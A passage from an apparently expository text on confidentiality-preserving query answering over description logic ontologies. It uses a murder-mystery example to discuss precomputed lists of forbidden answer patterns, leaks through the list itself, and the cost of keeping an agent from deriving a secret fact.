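An outside designer can do the heavy computation once, before the agent starts. Besides views, Cuenca Grau and colleagues describe obstructions, which are lists of forbidden patterns. The censor withholds any answer that implies one of them. For a friend who knows all five conditionals, the patterns would be a, c, g and f. The system then only has to check each answer against this short list, and it can do so without storing the reason g is on it.

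The list should not depend on whether f is true. If the designer adds f only after finding that it follows from the data, anyone who reads the list learns f. A list based only on the conditionals and the policy would be the same whatever the data, but the choice of policy can still reveal something. If a list of forbidden answers included "the gardener is the murderer" and had no entry for any other suspect, a reader would conclude that the gardener did it, so the designer would have to include all the suspects.

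Advance preparation also makes the system less helpful, because a system that works from a fixed list must choose between c and d before anyone asks a question. Bonatti and colleagues prove that changes to the ontology and the policy cannot reproduce the longest honeymoon if they are made without regard to the data.

The main weakness is that the preparation covers only what the designer foresaw. Suppose that d→f becomes public after the designer has compiled the list. Then d and b each lead to f on their own, so the list should contain every atom. But adding d comes too late if the friend has already heard it. *Assessing the Exposure to Public Knowledge in Policy-Protected Description Logic Ontologies* studies how to determine whether knowledge already made public violates a policy. Such a check can detect that a secret has been disclosed, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

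An agent that is supposed not to derive f faces the same problem with its own beliefs. If it can still use conditionals that mention f, it must set each new premise aside until the premise has been checked against all its other beliefs, or it may derive f in the meantime. These checks take more computation as the agent acquires more beliefs, and they delay its use of harmless premises as well as dangerous ones.

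The three-step algorithm avoids most of this work because it never uses a premise that contains f. It could store d→f at once without risk of deriving f. But, as with forgetting, other words may still express the forbidden conclusion. Suppose the novel reader learns that if the gardener lied about his evening, the man who looks after the roses is the murderer. This premise does not contain f, so if the algorithm reasons about new atoms as it does about old ones, it will combine the premise with g and answer "Yes" when asked whether the man who looks after the roses is the murderer.
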